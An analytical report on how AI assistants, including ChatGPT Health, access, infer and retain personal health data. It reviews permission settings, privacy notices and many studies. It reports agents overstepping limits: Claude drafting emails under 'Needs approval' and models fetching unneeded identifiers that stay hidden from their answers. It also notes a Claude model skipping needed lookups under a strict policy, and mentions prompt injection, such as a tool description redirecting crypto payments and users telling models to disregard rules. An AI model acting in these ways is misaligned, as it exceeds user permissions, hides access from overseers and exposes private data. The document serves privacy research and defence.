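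OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings. With "Always ask", ChatGPT asks before it reads anything or makes a change. "Allow read actions" lets it read without asking, but it still asks before making changes. "Allow low-risk actions" approves anything OpenAI considers low-risk, while riskier actions may need confirmation. "Allow all actions" carries a warning of elevated risk.

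Under the default, ChatGPT can read a user's blood tests without asking but should ask before emailing them to someone. A user could hardly guess this from the name, because few people think of reading a medical record as an "action", let alone a low-risk one. OpenAI's reasoning makes sense if the risk is an irreversible action, but the assistant can also harm privacy by using the right data at the wrong moment. Someone who asks for lunch suggestions while sharing their screen with colleagues may not want an answer that mentions their coeliac disease.

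OpenAI justified the change by reporting that more than 70% of Health users already let ChatGPT use the data without asking each time. (This is separate from the 70% of conversations that testers held outside the health area.) People quickly tire of prompts, which supports OpenAI's case but also makes a high approval rate poor evidence of what they want. Up to 30% of users had kept the prompts, and new users who want them now have to find the setting.

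The new arrangement resembles an ordinary phone permission, which also stays in effect after a single "allow". But a phone permission goes to one app, usually with a fairly clear purpose, while approval in ChatGPT covers whatever the user might discuss.

### What remains after disconnecting

When a user disconnects a hospital or Apple Health, OpenAI deletes the synced copy from its systems within 30 days. Withdrawing a phone permission does not delete the copies on a developer's servers.

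Health information in conversations, however, stays in the user's history until the user deletes those conversations. If a parent switches the feature off for a teenager's linked account, OpenAI likewise deletes the synced data and keeps the chats.

Information can also remain in memories. OpenAI states that ChatGPT does not create memories directly from synced data, but it can create them from conversations that use the data. For example, if a user asks about a synced lab report and mentions that they are trying to raise their iron levels, ChatGPT may remember the goal and bring it up months later in a chat about dinner. Users can delete memories, but OpenAI does not list them among the data it deletes when a user disconnects, so they presumably remain.

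OpenAI is less clear about two other cases. The first is ChatGPT's profile of the user's conditions, medications and family history, which users build partly by confirming entries from their records. On its help page, OpenAI doesn't explain what happens to those entries when the user disconnects the source. The second is when a user turns off a single category, such as cycle tracking, in the phone's settings. This stops the sharing of new data, but OpenAI promises to delete old data only when the user disconnects the whole source.

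A temporary chat avoids some of these problems. By default, it uses neither memories nor plugins and creates no new memories, so it should not draw on connected health data. Since August, users have been able to personalise a temporary chat, which lets it use their plugins.

### The privacy notice and the help page

The *Health Privacy Notice* is the more formal document and the help page the more practical one. Their contents overlap less than one might expect:

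| | Privacy notice | Help page |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of data | Medical records, test results, prescriptions, vital signs and "other data" about physical or mental health | Mostly named by source, with examples such as sleep and workouts |
| Sources | Medical providers, Apple Health, Health Connect | The same, plus One Medical and Function Health by name |
| Outside companies that process the data | Types of company, such as cloud providers | Not covered |
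| Use in unrelated chats | Not mentioned | Explained, with the restaurant example |
| Deletion after disconnecting | Not covered | Within 30 days |

A user who read only the notice would learn that OpenAI handles prescription information, but not that this information might come up in a conversation about restaurants. The help page omits the fact that outside vendors may process the data.

The notice's categories are also much broader than the phone's. OpenAI lists four kinds of data and a general entry for the rest, while Google has dozens of separate permissions. Readers can't tell from OpenAI's list whether ChatGPT can access clinical notes, for instance. The list also has no category for inferred data, although OpenAI mentions elsewhere in the notice that ChatGPT detects health trends. The general entry probably covers both, as well as almost anything else.

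The notice is least informative about who receives the data. It refers to "vendors and service providers", which is accurate but not very informative, and names none of them, although in January OpenAI named b.well as the company that connects it to hospitals. Washington's law doesn't require the notice to name vendors. The omission matters more as the feature spreads. OpenAI's help page now describes how to use Health with a "dot", an always-on ChatGPT agent, and since October some subscribers have been able to exchange text messages with their dot through a messaging company called Linq. If a dot texts a user about a blood test, Linq will presumably carry the message.

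The two documents are similar on model training, but the policy they describe has changed. In July, OpenAI promised not to train its foundation models on connected health data, or on conversations that used it, regardless of the user's training setting. An earlier version of OpenAI's help page, from after the September change, has the same promise. In the November notice and the current help page, this protection covers only the synced data. Conversations that refer to that data, and content derived from it, follow the user's settings.

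A user might ask why they have been tired, and ChatGPT might answer that their iron was low in March and lower in June. The lab reports behind that answer are synced data, so OpenAI won't train on them. The answer repeats their contents, but it is part of a conversation, so OpenAI may train on it unless the user has turned off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting. Someone who has read that OpenAI doesn't train on synced health data would probably not expect this.

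OpenAI's stated reason is to make ChatGPT "a more capable health assistant", which could benefit users. But people who linked their hospital in July did so under a stronger promise, and the notice has no separate rule for conversations they had under that promise. If OpenAI trained on those conversations, the FTC might well ask whether the company had broken its promise, as it did with GoodRx. Nothing in OpenAI's documents indicates that it has trained on them.

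The documents still differ slightly on memories. In the notice, OpenAI tells users that the training setting also applies to them, while the help page mentions only conversations and content derived from health data. Memories may count as derived content, but most readers wouldn't think of them that way.

Neither document describes a log that would show users which records ChatGPT opened to write an answer. In September OpenAI introduced a Privacy Center, which collects explanations of memory, data use and connected apps, with links to the relevant settings. OpenAI doesn't describe it as a record of what ChatGPT has read.

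### OpenAI's safeguards and how far outsiders can check them

OpenAI encrypts all chats and adds further encryption for connected health information. Its more distinctive safeguard is an additional check before ChatGPT does something in another plugin that could disclose health information, such as sending a training plan to the user's running partner. The check is meant to confirm that the sharing matches the request, and ChatGPT may also ask the user. OpenAI tests these safeguards by "red-teaming", in which testers try to defeat them, but its announcement and help page don't include the results.

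This check has become more important because ChatGPT can now access much more than health data. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports that users can combine their health data with other apps in one conversation. By the end of October, those could include email, calendars, bank accounts and a credit report. The health notice covers only the health feature, so a user with all of these connections would need to read several documents to learn what ChatGPT can access, and would still not know what it might combine.

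People may also misjudge how separate the health feature is. OpenAI stopped confining health data to a separate space with the July launch, but CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026) introduced the feature as "a dedicated space". That description fits the Health tab, where people connect and browse their records, but it is misleading about how the data is used.

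### Do permission settings do what their labels promise?

Outsiders can test whether an assistant's settings work as labelled even when they can't inspect its code, as with ChatGPT. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) ran such tests in May and June 2026 on five products: the chat versions of ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, two desktop agents (Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex), and ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote web browser.

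They set up each product in a clean environment with a new account. They gave the chatbots access to a test Gmail account and the desktop agents access to a folder of files, then asked for ordinary tasks, such as drafting and sending an email, under each available setting. Finally, they withdrew the access and checked whether the agent had lost it. The tests didn't involve health data, but a chatbot connects to an email account in much the same way as it connects to a hospital.

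The clearest mismatch was in Claude, which offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking. In the browser's log, the system had marked the step as not requiring approval. When Claude was asked about this, its response was that it had inferred permission from the request. Michael and Roesner reproduced the behavior at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July.

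The researchers had asked for a draft, so Claude was not doing anything unwanted. But the "Needs approval" label was an inaccurate declaration about access, because a model could decide that approval wasn't needed, and users could not turn that exception off without cutting off the tool entirely. If the same setting governed a hospital connection, a user might believe that the assistant would always ask before opening their records.

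Claude Cowork users could not withdraw permission to read or delete files in a folder once they had granted it during a session. The permission did not carry over to new sessions, but it still applied if someone reopened the old one. Codex was more open about its automatic reviewer, which was off by default and had its own setting, but that setting applied to every tool in a session at once.

ChatGPT's chat version asked for approval of every action that a permission covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve anything in advance. Agent mode had no permission settings and never asked for approval. It freely opened Gmail in its remote browser, which the chat version could not do without permission.

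These findings describe the assistants as they were when tested. The walkthroughs of ChatGPT ended in early June, and by mid-September it was approving low-risk actions automatically by default. A company's published account of how its assistant asks for permission can therefore become outdated within about three months, which is a good reason to date any declaration and keep the old versions.

Michael and Roesner cite a 2026 analysis of 18 commercial web agents by Zhang and Wang, who found similar problems. They found that permissions were too coarse, that options for withdrawing access were missing or deceptive, and that the access that took effect was broader than what users had authorised in a single interaction.

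### Twenty-one proposals for user-controlled permissions

Researchers have proposed many alternatives. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems, published between 2024 and 2026, that let each user set their own rules for an agent. (Roesner co-wrote two of them.) The review looked at three qualities:

- The user should have little work to do. Twelve systems aim for this, for example by letting people write rules in ordinary language or by predicting the rules from the request.
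- The rules should be precise enough for software to apply them without interpretation. Eleven systems base their rules on formal methods of this kind.
- Ordinary software, or the user, should enforce the rules, because an AI model that checks another model can make mistakes or fall for instructions hidden in an email or web page. Twelve systems meet this condition.

None of the 21 systems has rules that are at once easy to write, formally precise and enforced by ordinary software. The first two conflict most, since rules that are easy to write, such as "don't share anything too personal", are usually imprecise.

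Most of the commercial products let users change their permissions later, but only six of the 21 research proposals clearly did. The others mostly treat a decision as final, which suits a research test better than it suits a person who links a hospital during an illness and wants to unlink it a year later.

A more basic limitation for health data is that all but one of the proposals require users to trust the company that runs the agent. They are designed to stop a confused or manipulated agent from sending data to the wrong outsider, but would not prevent the company from training on a conversation or passing it to a vendor. Permissions can't replace a privacy notice for those uses, because users must rely on what the company tells them about how it handles data on its servers.

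### What custom GPTs disclosed in 2024

OpenAI's health feature comes from a large company with lawyers, but much of what an assistant can reach comes from smaller developers. The best evidence on them is *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2025), a study of custom GPTs, which were versions of ChatGPT that anyone could configure and publish. A custom GPT could include Actions, which connected it to outside services. The study covers 119,274 custom GPTs and 4,592 Actions, collected in May 2024. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would retire custom GPTs and let their makers move them to plugins, so the results are partly historical.

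Each Action's specification described, in ordinary language, every piece of data the Action could receive, so that the model could select what to send. The researchers could work from these descriptions without running the Actions. They used a language model to sort the descriptions into data types, and then to compare each type with what the Action's privacy policy disclosed.

Half of the Actions collected at least five data items, and a fifth collected ten or more. Among the GPTs that used Actions, 9.1% had one that collected passwords, access keys or similar credentials, although OpenAI prohibited collecting them. Some needed the credentials to sign in to a service for the user, but there are safer ways to do that.

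Wu and colleagues report as their main result that only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed their data collection. In their detailed results, that figure also includes Actions with vague disclosures, one of which collected 20 types of data and disclosed all of them only vaguely. The share that clearly disclosed everything must therefore be lower. However, nearly half of the Actions disclosed more than half of what they collected, so most of the failures were partial. The automated check also erred on the strict side. Two people reviewed a sample by hand and found that about 13% of the disclosures it had marked as missing or wrong were adequate.

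More than a third of the policies appeared on more than one Action. Among those that appeared at least four times, a third belonged to another company whose service the Action used, such as Google, and 27% were empty. A few consisted of a single pixel of the kind websites use to track visitors.

Some of this was due to inexperience. Nearly 2% of the GPTs with Actions still contained one of OpenAI's example Actions, and a few were connected to a fictional pet shop. OpenAI made matters worse by requiring a privacy policy for each Action but none for the GPT as a whole. It also didn't show users which Actions a GPT contained, so they could not tell which policies to read.

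One of the GPTs, a health assistant called *Pneumonia Symptom Inquiry and X-Ray Analysis*, required users to upload their X-rays and sent the images to an outside server. Wu and colleagues could not open its privacy policy. OpenAI's own health notice has weaknesses, but anyone can read it and hold the company to it.

### Why Google's list of data types was not enough

Wu and colleagues classified the data starting from the list of data types in Google's Data safety form. Three people independently labelled 1,000 of the 40,261 data descriptions and discussed every disagreement. They added a type where nothing on the list fitted, and replaced a vague entry for "domain specific data" with precise ones such as weather and vehicle information. The final list has 79 types, about twice as many as Google's current list.

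When the language model applied the longer list to all the descriptions, 35% still matched no type on it. The researchers went through these and added 66 more types, for a total of 145 in 24 categories, but 8% of the descriptions remained under "other".

Google's form has no entry for passwords or security keys, understandably, since phone apps normally receive a password only for their own service. An assistant may act for a user in several services and need credentials for each. The final list also includes legal inquiries, instructions for generating text or images, and details of the other applications a user has connected. An AI declaration that borrowed Google's list unchanged would have to put all of this under vague or ill-fitting entries. Whoever drew up the list would also have to keep updating it, since new kinds of tools bring new kinds of data.

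Phone users already struggled to tell Android's permissions apart, so few people would read through a list of 145 data types.

The list is difficult to use because it is long and because some entries describe what the data is about, while others describe only its form. "Medical record" indicates the subject, but a search query can contain a diagnosis, a legal problem or a question about football. Only 0.3% of the GPTs with Actions collected anything classed as health information, while 46.5% collected search queries, meaning some raw or processed form of what the user had typed.

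A GPT called *Healthy Chef* suggested recipes using two Actions. One looked up recipes and received only the user's ingredients and dietary preferences. The other, from an advertising company, received the user's whole query, including the health details in it. A declaration could truthfully list the advertiser as receiving "search queries" and not "health information", and a person with diabetes would wrongly conclude that the advertiser doesn't receive details of their condition. The "Other User Content" entry on Apple's label has the same weakness.

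Wu and colleagues also classified only the data that goes into a tool. That was the right measure for Actions in 2024, because the worry was that outside developers were collecting this data. With connected sources, the more sensitive data goes from the tool to the assistant. A hospital connection might receive only a request for recent test results and return ten years of records. It would look almost harmless on a list of what the tool collects.

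## What AI systems read and infer beyond declared categories

An AI assistant differs from a phone app in at least five ways, and each could make an accurate list of data categories less informative:

| | Phone app | AI assistant or agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of data | The developer's code fixes what the app reads | The model picks sources and records for each request |
| Conversation | Health data mostly arrives through a permission or a form the developer designed | Users can type anything, on any subject |
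| Combination | Joining several sources takes deliberate work by the developer | The model reads several sources side by side |
| Memory | The app stores the kinds of data its developer planned for | The system can keep a fact from one conversation and bring it into another |
| Other people | Mostly in contacts, messages and photos | Also in medical records, documents and whatever the user mentions |

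Most experiments on these differences use invented people and simulated tasks, so they are better evidence of what AI systems can do than of how often they do it.

### How agents choose what to read

An agent booking a taxi from the airport needs to know the arrival terminal. It could ask the user, check a public flight tracker or open the user's travel account, which also contains their passport details. *PRIVACYSKILLS* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) introduces 55 such tasks, in which all three routes give the same answer, and tests five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

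The models opened the private account in 30% of successful runs. The most careful one, gpt-oss-120b, did so in only 10%, largely because it often asked the user instead. When the models were told that the user was unavailable, its rate rose to 42% and the average for all five rose to 45%. People often use agents to avoid answering questions, so the higher figures may be closer to real use.

An instruction to protect the user's privacy hardly changed the average (29%). A short label rating how intrusive each source was lowered it to 23%, and the instruction and labels together lowered it to 15%. Sensitivity labels may therefore help agents even if few people read them. Most of these models were fairly small, though, and commercial assistants may behave differently.

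An agent can also read too much from a source it has good reason to open. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,182 invented tasks, each of which the model could complete without reading unneeded data. In some tasks, the agent needed two laboratory results and could request either those two fields or the patient's whole record.

The models read sensitive data they didn't need for the task in 7% to 52% of cases. Those that completed more tasks tended to do this more often. Claude Sonnet 4 completed the most tasks (86%) and had the highest rate of unneeded reading, while the smallest Llama model was lowest on both measures. GPT-5.1 was an exception, completing almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 with a rate of 21%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. But all ten used the same tools, so a truthful declaration of what each could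 access would have been identical.

### Lookups that never appear in the answer

When language models only answered questions, a company could protect privacy by filtering the answers. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) points out that an agent has no single checkpoint, because data also passes through its searches, the results it retrieves and its memory. *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) measures how much unneeded access an auditor would miss by checking only the answers.

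The researchers created 100 synthetic patient records and gave each model three tools. One returned clinical information, another returned laboratory results, and the third returned ten identifiers, such as the patient's name, address and Social Security number. The third tool's description restricted it to tasks that needed the identifiers, which were made-up values that the researchers could search for afterwards. In each trial, the model first chose which tools to call. It then lost access to the tools and wrote its answer from what it had fetched.

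Five of the tasks, such as staging kidney disease or checking for drug interactions, needed no identifiers, while four others, such as looking up a patient's date of birth, required them. At one extreme, the system instructions encouraged the model to gather everything, and at the other they set a strict policy based on HIPAA's minimum-necessary standard. The user's request was either plain or one of six versions that pressed the model to fetch more. Lee and colleagues ran 374,000 trials on five models.

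These were the results for the tasks that needed no identifiers, leaving out the trials that encouraged the model to gather everything:

| Model | Fetched identifiers | Fetched them and left them out of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |

For the first three models, between 43% and 52% of the unneeded lookups were not evident in the answer. Under the strictest policy, the models made fewer unneeded lookups, but 48% to 93% of those were not evident. Answers written after an unneeded lookup scored no higher for completeness, so the lookups had no clear benefit.

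The rates in the table are much higher than a cooperative user would see, because six of the seven versions of the request applied pressure. When the request was plain, the first three models fetched identifiers in only 0.3% to 1.3% of trials. Under the strictest policy, hidden lookups happened only when the user claimed to have approval or told the model to disregard the rules. The differences between models are also less certain than they look, because the tests used one set of wording for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and five for the others, and the models' reasoning settings differed.

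Lee and colleagues then tested a check before each access, in which a model approved or blocked the lookup without seeing the identifiers. They applied it to 5,188 identifier lookups that DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the strictest policy. Without the check, DeepSeek had made a hidden, unneeded lookup in 3.7% of trials. The rate fell to about 0.02% when DeepSeek reviewed its own proposals and to zero when Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed them. DeepSeek wrongly blocked only 1.3% of the lookups that a task needed, and Claude only 0.6%.

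This is a best case, because the judges received the same rule the researchers used to decide which tasks needed identifiers. In a real hospital, somebody would have to write such a rule for every kind of task. Restrictions can also make a careful model too cautious. Claude Opus 4.8 never fetched identifiers it didn't need, but under the milder of the two restrictive policies it skipped 15.4% of the lookups it did need.

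### What people reveal by talking

People can withhold their diagnoses on a phone's permission screen and still type them into a chat. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, estimated how much a single conversation reveals. They took 240 profiles from a US national health survey and had one language model play each person while another played a chatbot offering support. They instructed the first model to treat personal information as private by default. A third model then read only the transcript and tried to infer 21 facts about the person, such as age, occupation and whether they were receiving counselling.

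On average, the model found evidence for nine of the 21, and its first guess about these was right 76.5% of the time. Longer conversations revealed only slightly more than shorter ones. In 239 of the 240 conversations, the model recovered at least one sensitive fact about the person's mental health.

That last figure is less striking because the conversations were about mental health. Medications came up in only 12 of them and physical illness in one. A chat can include any category of data, but it mostly includes data related to its topic.

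The simulated people also revealed different facts from real people. Wang and colleagues compared the simulated conversations with real counselling transcripts and found almost the same number of facts in each (9.0 and 9.1). However, mental health conditions were evident in 97.5% of the simulated conversations and 57.5% of the real ones, while the person's sex was evident in 25% and 86%. The study therefore probably overstates how much people reveal about their mental health and understates how often they reveal basic details such as their sex.

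Some of these facts were explicit in the transcript, and the model inferred others. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier evidence of such inference. Researchers showed in 2013 that Facebook likes could reveal private traits, and Staab and colleagues found in 2023 that language models could infer a person's location, income and sex from ordinary text.

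Inferring personal facts from people's collected posts is now routine. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) inferred facts such as age, income and occupation with 86.7% accuracy on a standard test, and existing methods were within about two points. Its system is unusual because it traces its guesses to particular posts, citing evidence for more than 98% of them. An AI company could in principle show users which of their data had supported an inference.

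### Facts that no single source contains

An AI assistant may need little data to infer a health condition. In a hypothetical example, 2% of an assistant's users have an underactive thyroid. One user has withheld all medical records but has connected a smart thermostat, a shopping account and a step counter. From these, the assistant can see that the user has turned up the heating, bought shampoo for thinning hair and started walking less. It could infer that this user is more likely than the average user to have the condition.

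Suppose that turning up the heating is four times as common among people with the condition as among people without it. Buying the shampoo is five times as common, and walking less is three times as common. Statisticians call these numbers likelihood ratios. If the three signals are independent within each group, the ratios can be multiplied:

- The starting odds are 2 to 98, or about 0.0204.
- The combined likelihood ratio is 4 × 5 × 3 = 60.
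- The new odds are 0.0204 × 60, or about 1.22.
- The probability is 1.22 / (1 + 1.22), or about 55%.

If 200 of 10,000 users have the condition, then at rates that fit the ratios above, about 24 of those 200 and 20 of the other 9,800 would show all three signals. A user who shows all three therefore has a 24 in 44 chance, or about 55%, of having the condition. The user's declared categories would be home devices, purchases and fitness, none of which covers thyroid conditions.

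Real signals are rarely independent. In winter, healthy people also turn up the heating and walk less, so those two signals together are weaker evidence than the multiplication suggests. If walking less added nothing to the other two signals, the probability would be 29%. Even at 55%, the guess would be wrong for nearly half of the people it applied to, and they might get advice, or a note in the assistant's memory, about an illness they don't have.

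A language model can reach the same kind of conclusion, though it doesn't normally do this sum. In an example from Qiao and colleagues, an assistant preparing a weekly expense report reads a restaurant charge, a lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing that the lunch guest recruits for a competitor, and a web search about non-compete agreements. The report it sends to the user's manager mentions that the user may be looking for another job.

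The study used 1,000 constructed cases in which no single source supported the sensitive conclusion but two to five sources together did. Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and revealed the conclusion in 88.6% of cases. Privacy instructions made little difference. Since every case made the inference possible by design, these figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

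Applying least privilege to each source separately would not have helped, because the agent needed every one of those sources for its task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that least privilege has to cover whole workflows and the information an agent derives, as well as each separate access.

An assistant can also pass on clues without stating the conclusion they point to. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had five models write messages for invented users, such as to book a hotel or arrange a company dinner. The models' memory held records pointing to one sensitive fact about the user, such as a health condition, a religion or money trouble. The researchers counted only tasks that the model could complete without using that fact. Another model then read each message and offered up to three guesses about the sender.

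When told not to overshare, GPT-6.1 Sol never named the sensitive fact, but the guesser still identified it in 25% of cases. The rate was 16% for both Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. A message on behalf of a user with diabetes might ask the hotel for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies.

These rates are somewhat pessimistic. Huang and colleagues generated five messages per case and counted the case if any of them revealed the fact. They also told their guesser to look for private information, and few hotel clerks would look for it.

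In one version, the researchers removed the name of the condition from the records in memory. One record, for example, still listed glucose monitors and insulin but no longer mentioned diabetes. This hardly reduced the leakage from GPT-6.1 Sol. The guesser's first guess was right 20.6% of the time, down from 21.0%. People who withhold their diagnoses but share their purchases may get similarly little protection.

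### What memory adds

An assistant with memory can change what its user reveals next, while a phone app that stores a blood pressure reading usually doesn't. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) simulated 300 users, each with 24 personal facts from US census records, such as occupation, disability and household size. Each user had 80 conversations with an assistant. The system wrote summaries of the conversations in both versions of the simulation, but the assistant could read the earlier summaries in only one. A model then tried to infer the 24 facts from the summaries.

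By the later conversations, the summaries from the version with memory revealed more than those from the version without it, and the gap generally grew. The assistant with memory also gave better answers. After a user mentioned changing shifts in one conversation, the assistant assumed the shift work in a later reply. The user confirmed it and added a detail, which the system also recorded. More than a third of the replies carried forward something from an earlier conversation.

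Refusing to discuss a subject didn't protect users. In a version of the experiment where simulated users avoided stating personal facts, they refused more often if the true answer was sensitive, such as having a disability or no health insurance. After a refusal, the model's guess shifted towards the sensitive answer. Apple's HealthKit hides refusals from apps to prevent this kind of inference, but an AI assistant can see when someone avoids a question.

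When Kaneko and colleagues simply told the assistant not to state or assume personal facts unless the user raised them, leakage fell to about the level without memory, and most of the improvement in the answers remained. The users were simulated, although results from a pilot with eight people were in the same direction.

Memory in commercial products is harder to inspect. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested free accounts on five products in June and July 2026. For each of two invented people, they held ordinary-looking conversations that revealed 83 facts, without asking the assistant to remember any. They deleted the chat history but left memory on, then checked what information the product still had. Finally, they deleted the memory too, waited 48 hours and asked again.

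| Product | Facts it retained | Facts visible to the user in its memory | Answers that gave the fact after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81% | 40% | 27% |
| Replika | 59% | 39% | 13% |
| Copilot | 40% | 0% | 24% |
| Gemini | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude | 31% | 25% | 1% |

ChatGPT retained 91% of the health facts, but its list of memories showed users only about half of what it had retained. Some text also triggered storage by accident. When the researchers pasted in documents containing phrases such as "remember", the share of facts Copilot retained rose from 40% to 65%.

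The deletion results need more caution. Two days may be too short a wait, since OpenAI, for example, can take up to 30 days to delete synced health records. A few of the answers could also have been lucky guesses, although Jarin and colleagues chose unusual facts to make this unlikely. The study used only two invented people, so its comparisons between products are rough, and the products may have changed since the summer.

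In a separate test, the researchers gave Gemini access to email and used prompts designed to draw out its memories. Gemini put 59 of the 83 facts into messages to an outside recipient at least once, including health details that no conversation in that session had mentioned. A declaration could truthfully list "email" and "memory" as things the assistant can use, but few readers would realize that the contents of its memory could end up in an email.

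### Data about people who never agreed

Some of the facts in Gemini's emails were about relatives, such as their names. *IDP-Bench* (2026), a test of how language models handle information about several people, cites real conversations in which users revealed other people's details. In one, a journalist pasted in WhatsApp messages to get help with an article, and the people who wrote the messages had no chance to refuse.

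Health data often concerns relatives too. If a woman links her hospital records, the assistant may learn from her family history that her mother had breast cancer. The woman agreed to share "medical records", and a declaration listing them would be accurate, but it would not show that they also describe her mother. Linking an email account affects many more people, because the assistant gets information about everyone who has written to the user.

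### Phones had some of these problems first

A sceptic could reply that little of this is new. Android lets apps read a phone's motion sensors at ordinary sampling rates without a permission, and by 2012 researchers had shown that the readings could help reveal what a person was typing. Facebook can infer that someone uses a therapy app if the app contains Facebook's code. The permission to read contacts has always exposed the details of people who never agreed to share them, and *IDP-Bench* notes that social media apps could collect information about their users' friends. On this view, AI systems are a worse case of an old problem, and the record of phone apps is still a good guide to what will go wrong.

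Companies could infer health conditions from other data before AI assistants existed, but inference now takes so much less work that it can defeat rules written for apps. To infer pregnancy from shopping, a company used to need a reason to look for it, data to build a model and staff to do the work. The company therefore knew what it was inferring, and Google could reasonably ask developers to declare the personal data they collect "purposefully". An assistant might infer a thyroid condition when nobody at the company had ever thought about thyroids, and a rule that depends on the developer's purpose would miss this.

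AI systems select which data to read while they are running. This is closer to a difference in kind than in degree from health apps, because even a careful AI company can't state in advance which records its model will read next week.

A list of categories is still useful because it shows the outer limit of what the system can read. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, a separate tool retrieved the identifiers, so a hospital could have prevented every unneeded lookup by removing that tool for the five clinical tasks. This would be harder with real records, where doctors' notes often contain names and dates. The list can also help people without technical knowledge notice a mismatch, such as a recipe assistant with access to insurance details.

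Refusing a category still reduces what the system can infer. If the user in the thyroid example disconnected the shopping account, the combined likelihood ratio would fall from 60 to 12 and the probability from 55% to about 20%. The user would have no way of knowing that the shopping account mattered most, because "purchases" describes where the data comes from, not what it can reveal.

Adding inferred data to the list would help only up to a point. A list of everything a capable model might infer would be nearly endless and would look the same for every product, like the app forms on which developers tick every box. A list of the inferred facts that a company stores or acts on would be much shorter, and the company could check it against its own systems.

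## Ways to build and check a declaration for AI agents

Android enforces an app's manifest but not its store data form. Several research teams have tried to give AI agents a declaration that works like the manifest, where software checks what the agent does against a written list.

### A manifest for the programs agents use

Many agents reach outside data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A small program called an MCP server connects the agent to each service or data store. These servers often run on the user's computer with the same privileges as the agent, so a server that looks up addresses could also read private files.

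In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) gave each server a manifest modeled on Android's. To decide what a manifest should be able to list, they matched each of 16 uses of AI agents, drawn from 11 papers, to the closest Android permissions. A personal assistant needs access to the internet, calendar, notifications and file storage. A medical agent needs access to the internet, camera, microphone, file storage and body sensors.

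MCP servers mostly run on desktop computers, so the researchers then compared these permissions with Apple's system for the Mac. They dropped permissions tied to phone hardware, merged similar ones, such as precise and approximate location, and added desktop functions, such as reading the clipboard. The final list has 18 entries, including reading files, running commands, recording the screen and connecting to the internet.

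The trimmed list leaves out the calendar permission and the body sensors permission, which was the only one that referred to health. Almost all the remaining permissions cover parts of a computer rather than kinds of information. A server that fetches ten years of hospital records and one that fetches the weather could both declare "outgoing network access". AgentBound is therefore much better at containing malicious software than at showing patients what an assistant reads.

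The manifest sets the general limits, and when the agent starts the server, the user approves the details, such as one folder or one web address. The server runs in a container, a sealed-off environment that blocks access to everything else. Because few developers would write manifests on their own, the researchers had language models draft them from the source code of 296 popular servers.

The researchers report that the drafts were 80.9% accurate, but this figure rests on only 21 decisions by developers. They sent drafts to the developers of 96 servers, and 71 never answered. Seventeen accepted the draft, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The drafts matched 28 of these exactly, and 23 of the 29 differences in the rest were capabilities that the draft had left out. An omission does less harm here than on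 a store data form, because the container would block the undeclared capability and somebody would notice that the server had stopped working.

In security tests, the container stopped a server from stealing the user's login keys and stopped a maps server that secretly switched to an unknown address. It could not stop a server whose description told the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments, because the manifest allowed every step involved. The container added a few hundred milliseconds at startup and less than one millisecond per operation.

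### The least access for one request

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that works out the least access an agent needs for a single request, whereas a manifest covers everything a tool may ever do. The system uses "scopes", the permissions that online services offer when a user links an account. Each scope allows a set of operations, such as listing or deleting calendar events, and these sets overlap. Of Google Calendar's 37 operations, 24 are available through more than one scope.

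MiniScope first reads a service's public documentation to learn which operations each scope allows. The agent then submits a plan of the operations it intends to carry out. A solver picks a set of scopes that covers every operation in the plan and minimizes Σ cᵥxᵥ, where cᵥ is the number of operations scope v allows and xᵥ is 1 if the solver selects that scope and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a hospital portal has a scope for laboratory results that allows 3 operations, one for medications that allows 4, and one for the whole record that allows 20. An assistant plans to read the latest blood test and the medication list. The two narrow scopes together allow 7 operations, fewer than the 20 for the whole record, so MiniScope requests the two narrow ones. If the portal offered only the whole-record scope, MiniScope would have to request that.

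The user can refuse the request or allow it once, for the session, or always. A separate checker then compares each operation with what the user granted. It also holds the user's login details, so the agent never has them.

Zhu and colleagues tested the system with invented requests for ten real services, including Gmail and Slack. The system added 1–6% to the time the agent took, not counting the time people would spend on prompts. When language models chose the scopes instead, they often chose broader ones than the tasks needed. On tasks that involved several services, the weakest model's choices allowed an average of 2.19 times as many operations as necessary.

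The solver can also check products from outside. In late 2025 the researchers used it to compare the scopes that ChatGPT and Claude requested with the functions each product offered, and found six connections with excessive access. ChatGPT's Gmail connection allowed 50 operations but needed only 32. The extra operations included changing and deleting emails, although the product described the connection as read-only.

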